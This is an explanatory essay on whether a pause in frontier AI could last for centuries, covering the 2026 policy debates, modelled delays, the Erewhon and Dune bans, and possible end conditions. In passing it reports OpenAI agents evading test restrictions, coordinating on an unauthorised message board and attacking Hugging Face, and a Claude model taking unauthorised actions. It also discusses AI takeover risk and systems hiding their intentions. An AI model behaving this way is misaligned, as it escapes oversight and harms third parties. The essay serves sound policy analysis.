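# Could a Pause in Frontier AI Last for Centuries, and What Would It Cost in Science and Medicine?

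## What would a long pause cover, and where does the debate stand?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a pause would halt the building of more capable ones. Most people who want a pause want it to last until developers know how to make stronger systems safe. They worry most about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody knows how long the safety work would take. Advocates mostly talk about a pause lasting years, but a few, who think the problem may be extremely hard, have talked about centuries.

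The call for a pause first reached a wide public in early 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking the leading AI laboratories to stop developing powerful new models for six months. Elon Musk, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. Gizmodo reported that no firm policy followed and that Musk launched a competing AI company a few months later.

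The strongest models of December 2026 differ in kind from those of 2023. They work as agents, planning, writing code and using tools to reach a goal, and they have solved open problems in mathematics. They also do a good deal of AI research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company reached its goal of an automated "research intern" in September, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The agents' ability is uneven, though. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of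 a finished model. People still choose research priorities and decide what to deploy.

Whether all this makes AI itself improve faster is harder to measure. The best outside attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and AI assistance accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate of twice is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that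 METR found most informative.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They now think that, if nobody deliberately slows down, there will likely be a point in 2027 when a company would do better with automated AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. That forecast made a rather academic argument about pausing urgent in November.

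### Pause, ban and pacing

Whoever imposes a pause states a condition, and development resumes once someone meets it. Anthropic ran a small version in the summer of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which a Claude model took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

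A ban has no planned end. Legislators can of course repeal one, but nothing in it tells them when they should.

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability without stopping it. The leading companies prefer this word, which Axios called "more anodyne." OpenAI and Anthropic have held back some training runs and releases, but neither is stopping.

A long enough pause is hard to distinguish from a ban. If researchers had to learn how to build superintelligence safely before development could resume, and that took 300 years, about ten generations would live under a rule that felt to them exactly like a ban. The distinction would still affect what people did in the meantime, because a society that expects to resume has a reason to fund the research that would let it do so.

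### Three scopes

People who argue about a pause often have different things in mind for it to cover. Three versions are worth keeping apart.

(a) Under *the freeze*, today's models stay in use and developers build nothing stronger. Doctors, programmers and mathematicians keep the tools they have but lose whatever better models would have added. Most current proposals are close to this version. "Stronger" is hard to define because a company can often get more out of an old model by improving the software around it, and lawmakers have to decide whether that counts. A limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easier to define but would not cover such improvements.

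(b) *Specialised AI only.* Companies would withdraw general-purpose models, including those already on sale, while AI built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein structures, would remain legal. Anyone who now uses a general model to write code or read a scan would need a narrower replacement or go without.

(c) *No thinking machines.* The law forbids specialised AI as well. It would have to define where thinking starts, because chess programs, spam filters and route planners all do work that once required human thought. The American and British bills of 2026 target superintelligence and are much narrower than this.

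The three differ greatly in the losses they would cause and in how they would be enforced. A pause might deprive patients of a drug under (c) but not under (a). Inspectors could watch the few dozen giant data centres that matter for (a), but they could not watch every laptop, as (c) would require.

### The quarrel of autumn 2026

In June, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before, arguing that democratic governments, not companies alone, should decide the rules and safeguards.

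In July, OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. About 1,200 of them had found an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged some 70,000 messages in a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that on 3 September Sanders, a senator from Vermont, quoted some of the agents' messages and called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose description of the agents Sanders had also quoted, objected that pausing now would make an AI takeover more likely. He asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause used to make sure that the AIs about to set off a runaway acceleration were well supervised and aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what their developers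 intended.

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar published their bill on 23 September. Its terms, set out in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), combine a pause with a ban. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Superintelligence would be permanently illegal, with up to 20 years in prison for some violations. A system would count as superintelligence if it exceeded human cognitive ability or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Because the second test is about danger, a system might meet it even if it were worse than people at many things. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it has little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

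Britain has had a similar argument. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 members of the House of Commons and the House of Lords asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that the government answered that this was not the right approach. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, traced the bills in both countries to a growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control. Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot" in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*.

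Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made the fullest case for pacing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because a swarm like the one in July could do catastrophic damage if it were more capable and no better aligned. The September essay proposes three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the 2023 pause letter made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. Researchers can learn more from today's models, and Amodei believes that an extra year or two of study before AI reaches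 critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In the second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that safe AI is possible. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that safe AI is possible. The essay proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power over the pace of frontier development.

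The replies were quick. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down doesn't help and the driver has to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

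Much of this disagreement depends on how long it will take to make AI safe. If alignment needs a year or two of careful work, pacing may be enough, and the United States could perhaps slow down for that long without losing its lead over China. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, longer than any national lead would allow, so an international agreement becomes necessary. Amodei has not really argued the point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts more than he defends the claim that good choices can make the risks very small. Judging by the text of Amodei's essay, that seems fair.

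### How much time the proposals would buy

Under the speed limit in Amodei's second essay, a company that trains a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It is also delaying a model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks while its other research continues.

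Forecasters have put these measures through a model of how AI progress might accelerate:

| Measure | What it delays | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
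| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the delays are so small because researchers keep using the best model already in service while the newest one waits, and that model is only slightly behind. Häggström's rougher estimate is 84 days, from six generations of models at 14 days each, on the generous assumption that nothing progresses during the waits. The modelled delay of 37 days is less than half of that.

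Lifland, Gould and Bostock all used the AI Futures Project's model, so the rough agreement between their estimates is not independent confirmation. Lifland also considers the medians highly uncertain and suspects that the two or three days is slightly too low. But the model would have to be badly wrong for a 60-day wait to yield the year or two that Amodei hopes for. With no slowdown, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median arrival of superintelligence at perhaps early 2028. Another 126 days would move that to around mid-2028.

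Stricter waits are under discussion. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes requiring 90 days of public use before a model may help build its successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) mentions a rule suggested by the AI Futures Project that would allow only AIs trained at least nine months earlier to assist with AI research.

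A pause of centuries would be far longer than any of these delays. Three hundred years is about 109,600 days, roughly 870 times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait and 150 times the two years Amodei hoped for. A waiting period can be carried out by the people who wrote it, but a three-century halt would have to continue for many generations after everyone who agreed to it had died.

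### The hazard rate

For spans like that, the useful quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per year that something ends or fails, given that it has lasted so far. If this rate, h, is the same every year, the pause lasts one year with probability 1 − h and T years with probability (1 − h)^T. For small h, this is very nearly e^(-hT), where e is about 2.718.

A halt with a 1% chance of collapse each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (e^(-1)) and about a 5% chance of lasting three centuries (e^(-3)). For an even chance of lasting 300 years, the yearly risk of collapse would have to be about 0.23%, or one in 430.

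Failure here means that someone builds the forbidden system, or governments drop the rule, before anyone has met the condition for ending the pause. A pause that ends because researchers have learned to build safely does not count as a failure. The hazard can also change over time. It may fall as a new treaty becomes established, then rise again as computers get cheaper. In that case, the sum of the yearly hazards replaces hT.

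## Where does the idea of outlawing thinking machines come from?

The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer, had written it to apply Charles Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. He pointed out that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than any animal or plant had evolved. People played the role of natural selection by keeping and improving the useful machines. They were also building machines that regulated themselves, and Butler expected this ability to develop into the machines' equivalent of human intellect. He thought people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. They would probably live well, since the machines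 would depend on them for food, repairs and reproduction.

Butler's remedy was "war to the death" against every machine. He argued that if this was impossible, it proved that people were already slaves to machines. The argument is clever but not convincing, because people can be unable to do without something, such as bread, without being enslaved by it.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler rewrote the letter twice, and it grew into three chapters of his satirical novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872. The narrator crosses a mountain range into an unknown country, where a magistrate takes away his watch with a look of hatred. The town museum is full of broken steam engines, yet the people live roughly as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. Butler explains that a professor had once written a book proving that machines would replace the human race, and the country had believed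 it.

The professor's case is more careful than the letter's. He fears how fast machines are changing, not any existing machine. He argues that consciousness arose on an earth that was once a hot ball without any, so machines could develop it too. They have little now, but so do molluscs. He also answers objections, including the claim that machines can never become a form of life because they cannot reproduce without human help. He points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, and nobody denies that clover reproduces.

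Other Erewhonians trust that machines will always be servants. The professor answers that "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master", because people who don't use the best machines, or don't replace them with better ones, lose out to competitors who do. So each person has a reason to keep improving machines, even if stopping together would make everyone safer. Companies and governments now give much the same reason for not halting AI development on their own.

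He finds it harder to answer people who would not mind being the machines' pets. They expect to be treated kindly, and he concedes that most of humanity will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price. He replies only that the thought of his race being surpassed horrifies him.

Unlike the letter, the professor also considers the harm that destroying machines would do. He thinks people stripped of every tool and all mechanical knowledge would die out within six weeks, and that a sudden end to steam power would be like doubling the population without any more food. He therefore doesn't ask for total destruction. He would like to destroy five hundred years of improvements but will accept three hundred.

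One writer made a serious attempt to answer the professor. He argued that machines are extra limbs, as a spade is a longer forearm, and that man is a "machinate mammal". The Erewhonians preferred the professor's argument, but Butler himself seems to have got more out of the writer's view. In the 1901 preface, he recalled that it led to the theory in his later book, *Life and Habit*.

The Erewhonians finally destroyed every machine that had been in use for 271 years or less, and they forbade any further improvement. They settled on that limit after several years of wrangling over a mangle, a machine for pressing laundry that was popular with washerwomen. They ruled the mangle dangerous, and it was just new enough to be banned. The episode is satire, but people deciding which AI systems are too capable could end up with a similarly arbitrary limit.

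The country punishes illness as a crime, and its law treats inventors as if they had typhus fever. The civil war over the ban lasted for years and reportedly killed half the population. The opponents of machinery fought with the best weapons available and invented new ones during the war. After they won, they burned the engineering books and workshops.

The ban is about four hundred years old when the narrator arrives, according to Butler's ninth chapter, or about five hundred, according to the twenty-second. Breaches are so rare that the authorities can forgive a foreigner for having a watch. Scholars have dug up the surviving fragments and worked out what each machine did, but they study them only as antiquarians study the relics of a dead religion. The Erewhonians have therefore recovered much of the forbidden knowledge but don't want to use it.

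It is hard to know how seriously Butler meant any of this. When reviewers took the chapters for a joke at Darwin's expense, Butler denied it in the second edition, saying they were an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and were aimed at a different book. He had told Darwin in a letter, shortly before writing that edition's preface, that the book was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion*, a defence of Christianity from 1736. By his own account, then, the first detailed case for outlawing thinking machines was partly an example of bad argument. Some readers still took the prediction at face value. Around 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, and mentioned *Erewhon*.

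### The Butlerian Jihad

Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) made the idea famous. The novel is set in a far-future empire without computers, some ten thousand years after a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed them. Readers often take the name as a nod to Samuel Butler. *Dune notes*, a collection of passages and commentary on the essayist Gwern's website, reproduces the novel's glossary, which dates the crusade from 201 to 108 B.G. ("before the Guild"), a span of 93 years. The crusade targeted computers, thinking machines and conscious robots, and its chief commandment was "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

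Early in the book, the young hero, Paul Atreides, discusses the commandment with a Reverend Mother, a senior member of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood. *Do We Need Our Own Butlerian Jihad?* (Settecase, 2024) quotes their conversation. She tells Paul that men once handed their thinking over to machines, hoping to become free, but that this only "permitted other men with machines to enslave them." She says the commandment should instead forbid machines that "counterfeit a human mind."

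On her account, the oppressors were human. Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* agrees, saying that reliance on machines had produced a ruling class of technocrats and that people feared whoever designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself. It also suggests that Herbert needed the ban mainly to keep computers out of a story about power and society. Herbert did not expect computers to defeat humanity. In a nonfiction book about computers, quoted in *Dune notes*, he called the idea good drama for science fiction but added that "it ain't gonna happen."

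The prequels by Kevin J. Anderson and Herbert's son Brian, beginning with *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad* (2002), tell a different story. Twenty humans use thinking machines to seize power, then lose it to Omnius, a computer network that one of them has given too much autonomy. Omnius rules for about nine centuries. The revolt begins when a robot kills the infant son of a captive named Serena Butler, and in this version the crusade is named after her. Humans win by destroying the machine-held planets with nuclear weapons, which also kill millions of human slaves.

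The prequels thus turn a revolt against dependence and domination into a war for survival against a rogue AI. *Dune notes* argues that this does not fit Herbert's own books. One character, Alia, has inherited memories from the time of the jihad, yet wishes she had a "compliant machine" to advise her instead of a fallible human. She would hardly want one if she remembered a machine that had enslaved humanity. Another character explains that the jihad attacked "a machine-attitude as much as the machines". The argument seems right about the jihad, although a later Herbert novel includes a vision of machines hunting humanity to extinction.

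### How the ban in Dune lasts

In Herbert's novels, war destroyed the machines, and religion kept people from rebuilding them, because the commandment against them became part of the Orange Catholic Bible, the empire's blend of older scriptures. Distrust of computers also helps sustain the ban. It persists thousands of years later and extends in part to the humans who do a computer's work.

Those humans may be the ban's most important support. Mentats, people trained from an early age to calculate and analyse, advise the nobility. The Spacing Guild's navigators take a drug called spice to see a little of the future and steer ships safely between the stars. The Bene Gesserit train their minds and bodies for politics. The Reverend Mother tells Paul that the revolt "took away a crutch" and forced human minds to develop. An empire that can travel, trade and govern without computers has much less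 reason to bring them back. The Guild, which has a monopoly on space travel, would presumably fight anyone trying to build a navigating computer.

Even so, the ban is not completely effective. The Ixians, a people who manufacture advanced technology, build devices that resemble a mind. *Dune notes* interprets the vision of hunting machines as showing where Ixian work on self-guided weapons would eventually have led. The ban alone would not have saved humanity, which escapes by scattering so widely that no machine could find everyone and by breeding people whom such a hunter cannot detect.

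It is also unclear why the elite obey the ban. The Bene Gesserit invent and manipulate religions for their own ends, so they ought to see through a religious ban on thinking machines, and the machines would help them. *Dune notes* finds only irrational reasons for their obedience, left over from the jihad. This gap matters for real bans because a government with good advisers would ask what it was gaining by obeying.

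### From novel to slogan

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned the phrase into a proposal in a 2021 essay, *We Need a Butlerian Jihad Against AI*. He wanted people to find AI research abhorrent, much as they do the creation of human-animal hybrids, which was close to Herbert's idea of a taboo. Settecase answered the question in his own title with "kind of", and suggested that it might be time to shun generative AI, a much milder step than a crusade because anyone can take it without a law.

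In April 2026 the phrase appeared in a criminal case. Fortune (2026) reported that a 20-year-old Texas man had allegedly thrown a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, setting fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. According to Fortune, the complaint alleges that he meant to kill Altman.

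The Guardian reported that the suspect had posted online as "Butlerian Jihadist". According to The Decoder (2026), the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt found the name on Discord, a chat service. The suspect had joined the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the development of advanced AI, and in December he wrote there that it was "time to actually act". A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had no other connection with the group.

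Some people in Silicon Valley blamed critics of AI for inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). The suspect's username is weak evidence for that, because it suggests that he liked the comparison, but not that a novel or a campaign drove him to attack anyone.

The attack changed how people wrote about the phrase. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, had predicted that it would become a political term and lead to paranoia and violence, and saw the username as confirmation. In September, Weinberg (2026), in *whither the Butlerian Jihad?*, welcomed the growing protests against AI but complained that other responses had succumbed to "counter-productive adventurism".

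The comparison misleads people about what most campaigners want. Herbert's ban was permanent and its supporters imposed it by slaughter, whereas a pause has a condition for ending and PauseAI rejects violence. Herbert's crusaders also destroyed ordinary computers, so their ban belongs with the most extreme proposals, the laws against all thinking machines. The comparison fits the Sanders and Casar bill better on permanence, because the bill would outlaw superintelligence for good, but it relies on prison sentences and leaves most computing alone.

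The phrase also conflates two fears. Campaigners who worry that AI will escape human control are closer to the prequels' account, while those who worry that a few companies or governments will use AI to dominate everyone else are closer to the Reverend Mother's. A safe, obedient superintelligence would ease the first fear but might well heighten the second.

### What the stories assume

Herbert could make the ban in his novels last as long as the plot required without showing that any institution could sustain it, so the novels are not evidence that one could. For a real halt to have an even chance of surviving ten thousand years, its risk of collapse would have to average about 0.007% a year, or one in 14,400.

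The novels are more useful as a list of things a long ban might need. Butler's Erewhon lies behind mountains, so no neighbour with steam engines can threaten it, and its people have stopped wanting what they gave up. The empire in Herbert's Dune has a shared scripture and good substitutes for computers, though one of them depends on a fictional drug that lets people see the future. Religion and custom have upheld some real bans, so that part is less fanciful, but a modern government would also have rivals with their own computers.

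Both authors also needed a war to start the ban, and neither gave it a condition for ending. Erewhon's scholars study the old machines with no thought of using them again, whereas a society that had only paused AI development would need generations of people working on how to resume it safely.

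## Why might a pause need to last for decades or centuries?

Most people who want a long halt to AI say it should end when a condition is met, rather than on a set date. How long they expect that to take depends mostly on how hard they think it is to make superintelligence safe.

Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, proposes one of the earliest end points for a pause. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports his view that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In his view, China could otherwise steal a system during a runaway acceleration in AI progress, and the laboratories would then be unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

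The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence by about a decade. In its scenario *AI 2040*, which the group recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, a co-author, describes spreading development over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so." This is closer to a slowdown than a pause, since companies keep building. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Lifland explains that the group wants the extra time because its members don't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the work.

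In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) call for a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that alignment is extremely difficult. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially. But since nobody knows how hard alignment is, they would rather prepare for a long halt and let world leaders shorten it. They also expect leaders to want years to deal with mass unemployment and concentrated power, even if alignment turns out to be easy.

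The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The ban would also need "strong public buy-in" before anyone lifted it. The statement sets no timetable for meeting these conditions. More than 70,000 people have signed it. The argument for requiring scientific consensus is that no company should judge its own safety, and the argument for requiring public support is that everyone would bear the risk and should therefore have a say.

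Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's co-founder and president, go further. The preamble to their *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that the treaty has unlimited duration, although Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They want genetically enhanced researchers to solve alignment before that happens. Engineers normally learn from failures, they argue, but a failure with superintelligence might kill everyone. Researchers would have to succeed the first time, and Yudkowsky and Soares think that even today's geniuses aren't clever enough to do so.

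Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has talked about a pause of "just a few centuries". He compares advanced AI to a major evolutionary transition, such as the origin of multicellular life or of human intelligence. Such transitions normally took between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions of years, whereas technology companies plan around quarterly profits. When someone asked whether such a long pause was viable, Miller conceded that it might not be likely, but he had mainly wanted to remind people how large the change could be.

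The comparison gives little support for any particular length of pause. Three centuries is only 0.3% of 100,000 years, so on evolution's timescale it would hardly be a delay. Evolution was also slow partly because it works by blind trial and error, and people who can plan might need much less time. Miller's argument about commercial deadlines is stronger. If a mistake would bind every later generation, a company's wish to release a product this quarter is a poor reason to hurry.

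Some philosophers have considered far longer delays. The researcher Matthew Barnett collected several examples in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). William MacAskill suggested that humanity might reflect for a million years before taking irreversible steps. Bostrom once calculated that waiting more than 10 million years could be justified if it lowered existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects) by one percentage point. These figures show how much weight the distant future can carry in a utilitarian calculation, but nobody has offered them as a plan for governments.

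### Would a temporary pause ever end?

A pause meant to be short might become a very long one. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. Governments might pass an indefinite ban or regulate so strictly that nobody could comply. They might also keep extending a temporary pause, which Barnett thought they would do by default.

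The main reason is the standard of proof. If companies have to prove that a new system is safe, they must show that it isn't hiding its intentions, and nobody knows how to do that. Barnett was confident that companies couldn't do it in six months and doubted that they could in decades, "or perhaps even centuries".

A long pause would also make ending it look more dangerous. Barnett expected a compute overhang, in which computing power builds up unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Officials who expected this jump might keep renewing the pause, and people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as job losses, would encourage them.

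Barnett cites Germany, which announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy after the 2011 Fukushima accident and eventually phased it out altogether. But Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement that wanted the plants closed for good, which weakens the comparison with AI. An AI pause would need a similar movement to become permanent, though one may be forming.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wants something close to what Barnett fears, a moratorium that society would lift only after finding a compelling case for doing so. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he preferred "moratorium" to "pause" because "pause" implies that development resumes automatically. Ord also thinks a long moratorium might become normal and discourage speculative investment, which would make it easier to maintain.

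Barnett seems right about a pause that ends only with proof of safety. His argument is weaker if officials may accept some remaining risk. It also concerns what governments would want, and they could keep renewing a pause while somebody else broke it. Barnett thinks sustaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state. The overhang makes a pause harder to enforce, because a cheat could benefit from the same unused chips that frighten officials.

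### Which end conditions can anyone check?

Security is probably the easiest to test. An evaluator can hire skilled hackers to try to access a laboratory's model weights, although their failure wouldn't prove that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

Pollsters can measure public support. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' polling found 64% of people agreed with the October statement and 5% supported the status quo. But the statement gives no number for "strong" buy-in, and a majority could disappear between the poll and the launch.

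A survey could establish whether scientists agree, but someone would first have to decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent to tolerate. Even if the scientists agreed, they could be wrong. After a century-long halt, no expert would have worked with a system stronger than those of 2026.

Scher and colleagues suggest requiring the field of alignment research to have a years-long record of solving problems. A panel could inspect that record, but the record would come from weaker systems than the one awaiting approval. Scher and colleagues also expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. A good record should therefore raise confidence, but people will dispute how much.

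All of these stand in for something that nobody can yet check directly, namely whether a particular superintelligence would be safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has a framework that helps to explain the trouble. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three "security factors":

- *Safety progress* is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
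- *Risk evaluation* is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves.
- *Capability restraint* is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

A pause is a form of capability restraint that allows more time for safety progress, but without good risk evaluation nobody can tell when to start or end it. The endless pause that Barnett describes would combine strong restraint with poor evaluation.

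Carlsmith advises against waiting for formal proof or near-total consensus, because existential risk from sources other than AI keeps accumulating in the meantime. He would prefer that regulators decide one step at a time, approving each step when the evidence for it is good enough and then applying the restraint again at the next level.

Rival countries would find this hard to arrange. A national regulator can read a company's secrets without passing them to its competitors. But if an international body employed people from both the United States and China, each government would expect the other to learn whatever it submitted. The secrets could then help hidden projects and shorten the pause. Carlsmith thinks the problem may be solvable, but he has no ready answer.

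He is more hopeful about the incentives. In his illustrative example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if your rival does, and 10% if neither of you rushes. You have a reason to race if your rival is racing, but if your rival is waiting, breaking the pause would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so both countries may be content to keep waiting. However, the 10% assumes that somebody uses the time to make AI safer, and if that work stalled, the reason for waiting would disappear.

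### What would the time be for?

This is why Patel's question to Sanders, "Pause to do what?", needs a proper answer. Tech Times UK reported that Patel would support a pause only if it left AIs "capable enough to align their successors". A freeze could prevent developers from building such AIs, so its supporters need to identify work that can be done without them.

Alignment theory is one kind of research that could continue during a pause. Researchers don't need to train a frontier model to study what it would mean for a system to pursue its developers' intended goals, or how people could supervise a system smarter than they are. But they couldn't test their answers on the systems that matter, and Amodei raised a similar objection to the 2023 pause letter.

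Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would have more material to work with. Training automatically adjusts as many as trillions of weights, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice. Researchers can identify some internal features and switch them on, but they still don't understand most of a model's workings. They could spend decades studying existing models if the law let them keep those models. Their findings might not carry over to stronger systems, especially ones with a different design.

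Carlsmith wants AIs to do much of the alignment research, since human researchers are scarce and slow. Scher and colleagues think this would be an irresponsible gamble at present. They fear that early systems won't be able to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it will be more dangerous to use. This disagreement explains a good part of the gap between people who want a pause of a few years and people who want one of decades, because the research will take much longer if only humans can do it.

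Human enhancement is the slowest of the main options. Scientists would have to develop the genetic techniques, and the enhanced children would have to grow up and then solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade. If the science took 10 years, the children needed 25 to grow up and train, and they then worked on the problem for 20, the total would be 55 years. A second generation, enhanced further, would add at least 25 years.

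Carlsmith warns that enhanced people might also seek power, and that their values might differ from everyone else's. Society would have to decide whether it is ethical to create children for a job. Whole brain emulation, running a faithful copy of a human brain on a computer, would avoid the wait for children to grow up. He thinks it is still quite far off, but cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly, so a large increase in effort might help a lot. The emulations would need a lot of computing power, which the rules of the pause would have to allow.

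Governments could also use the time to build institutions, which requires no advance in AI. They could train inspectors, settle who has the authority to approve the next step, and improve relations with rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil disagree about how soon AIs will surpass every human expert, but both think the United States should stop antagonising China if safety is going to depend on a global treaty (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Keeping institutions effective for a century may be harder than founding them, because inspectors who see nothing new in their whole careers are unlikely to be very alert.

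### How the speed of the work sets the length

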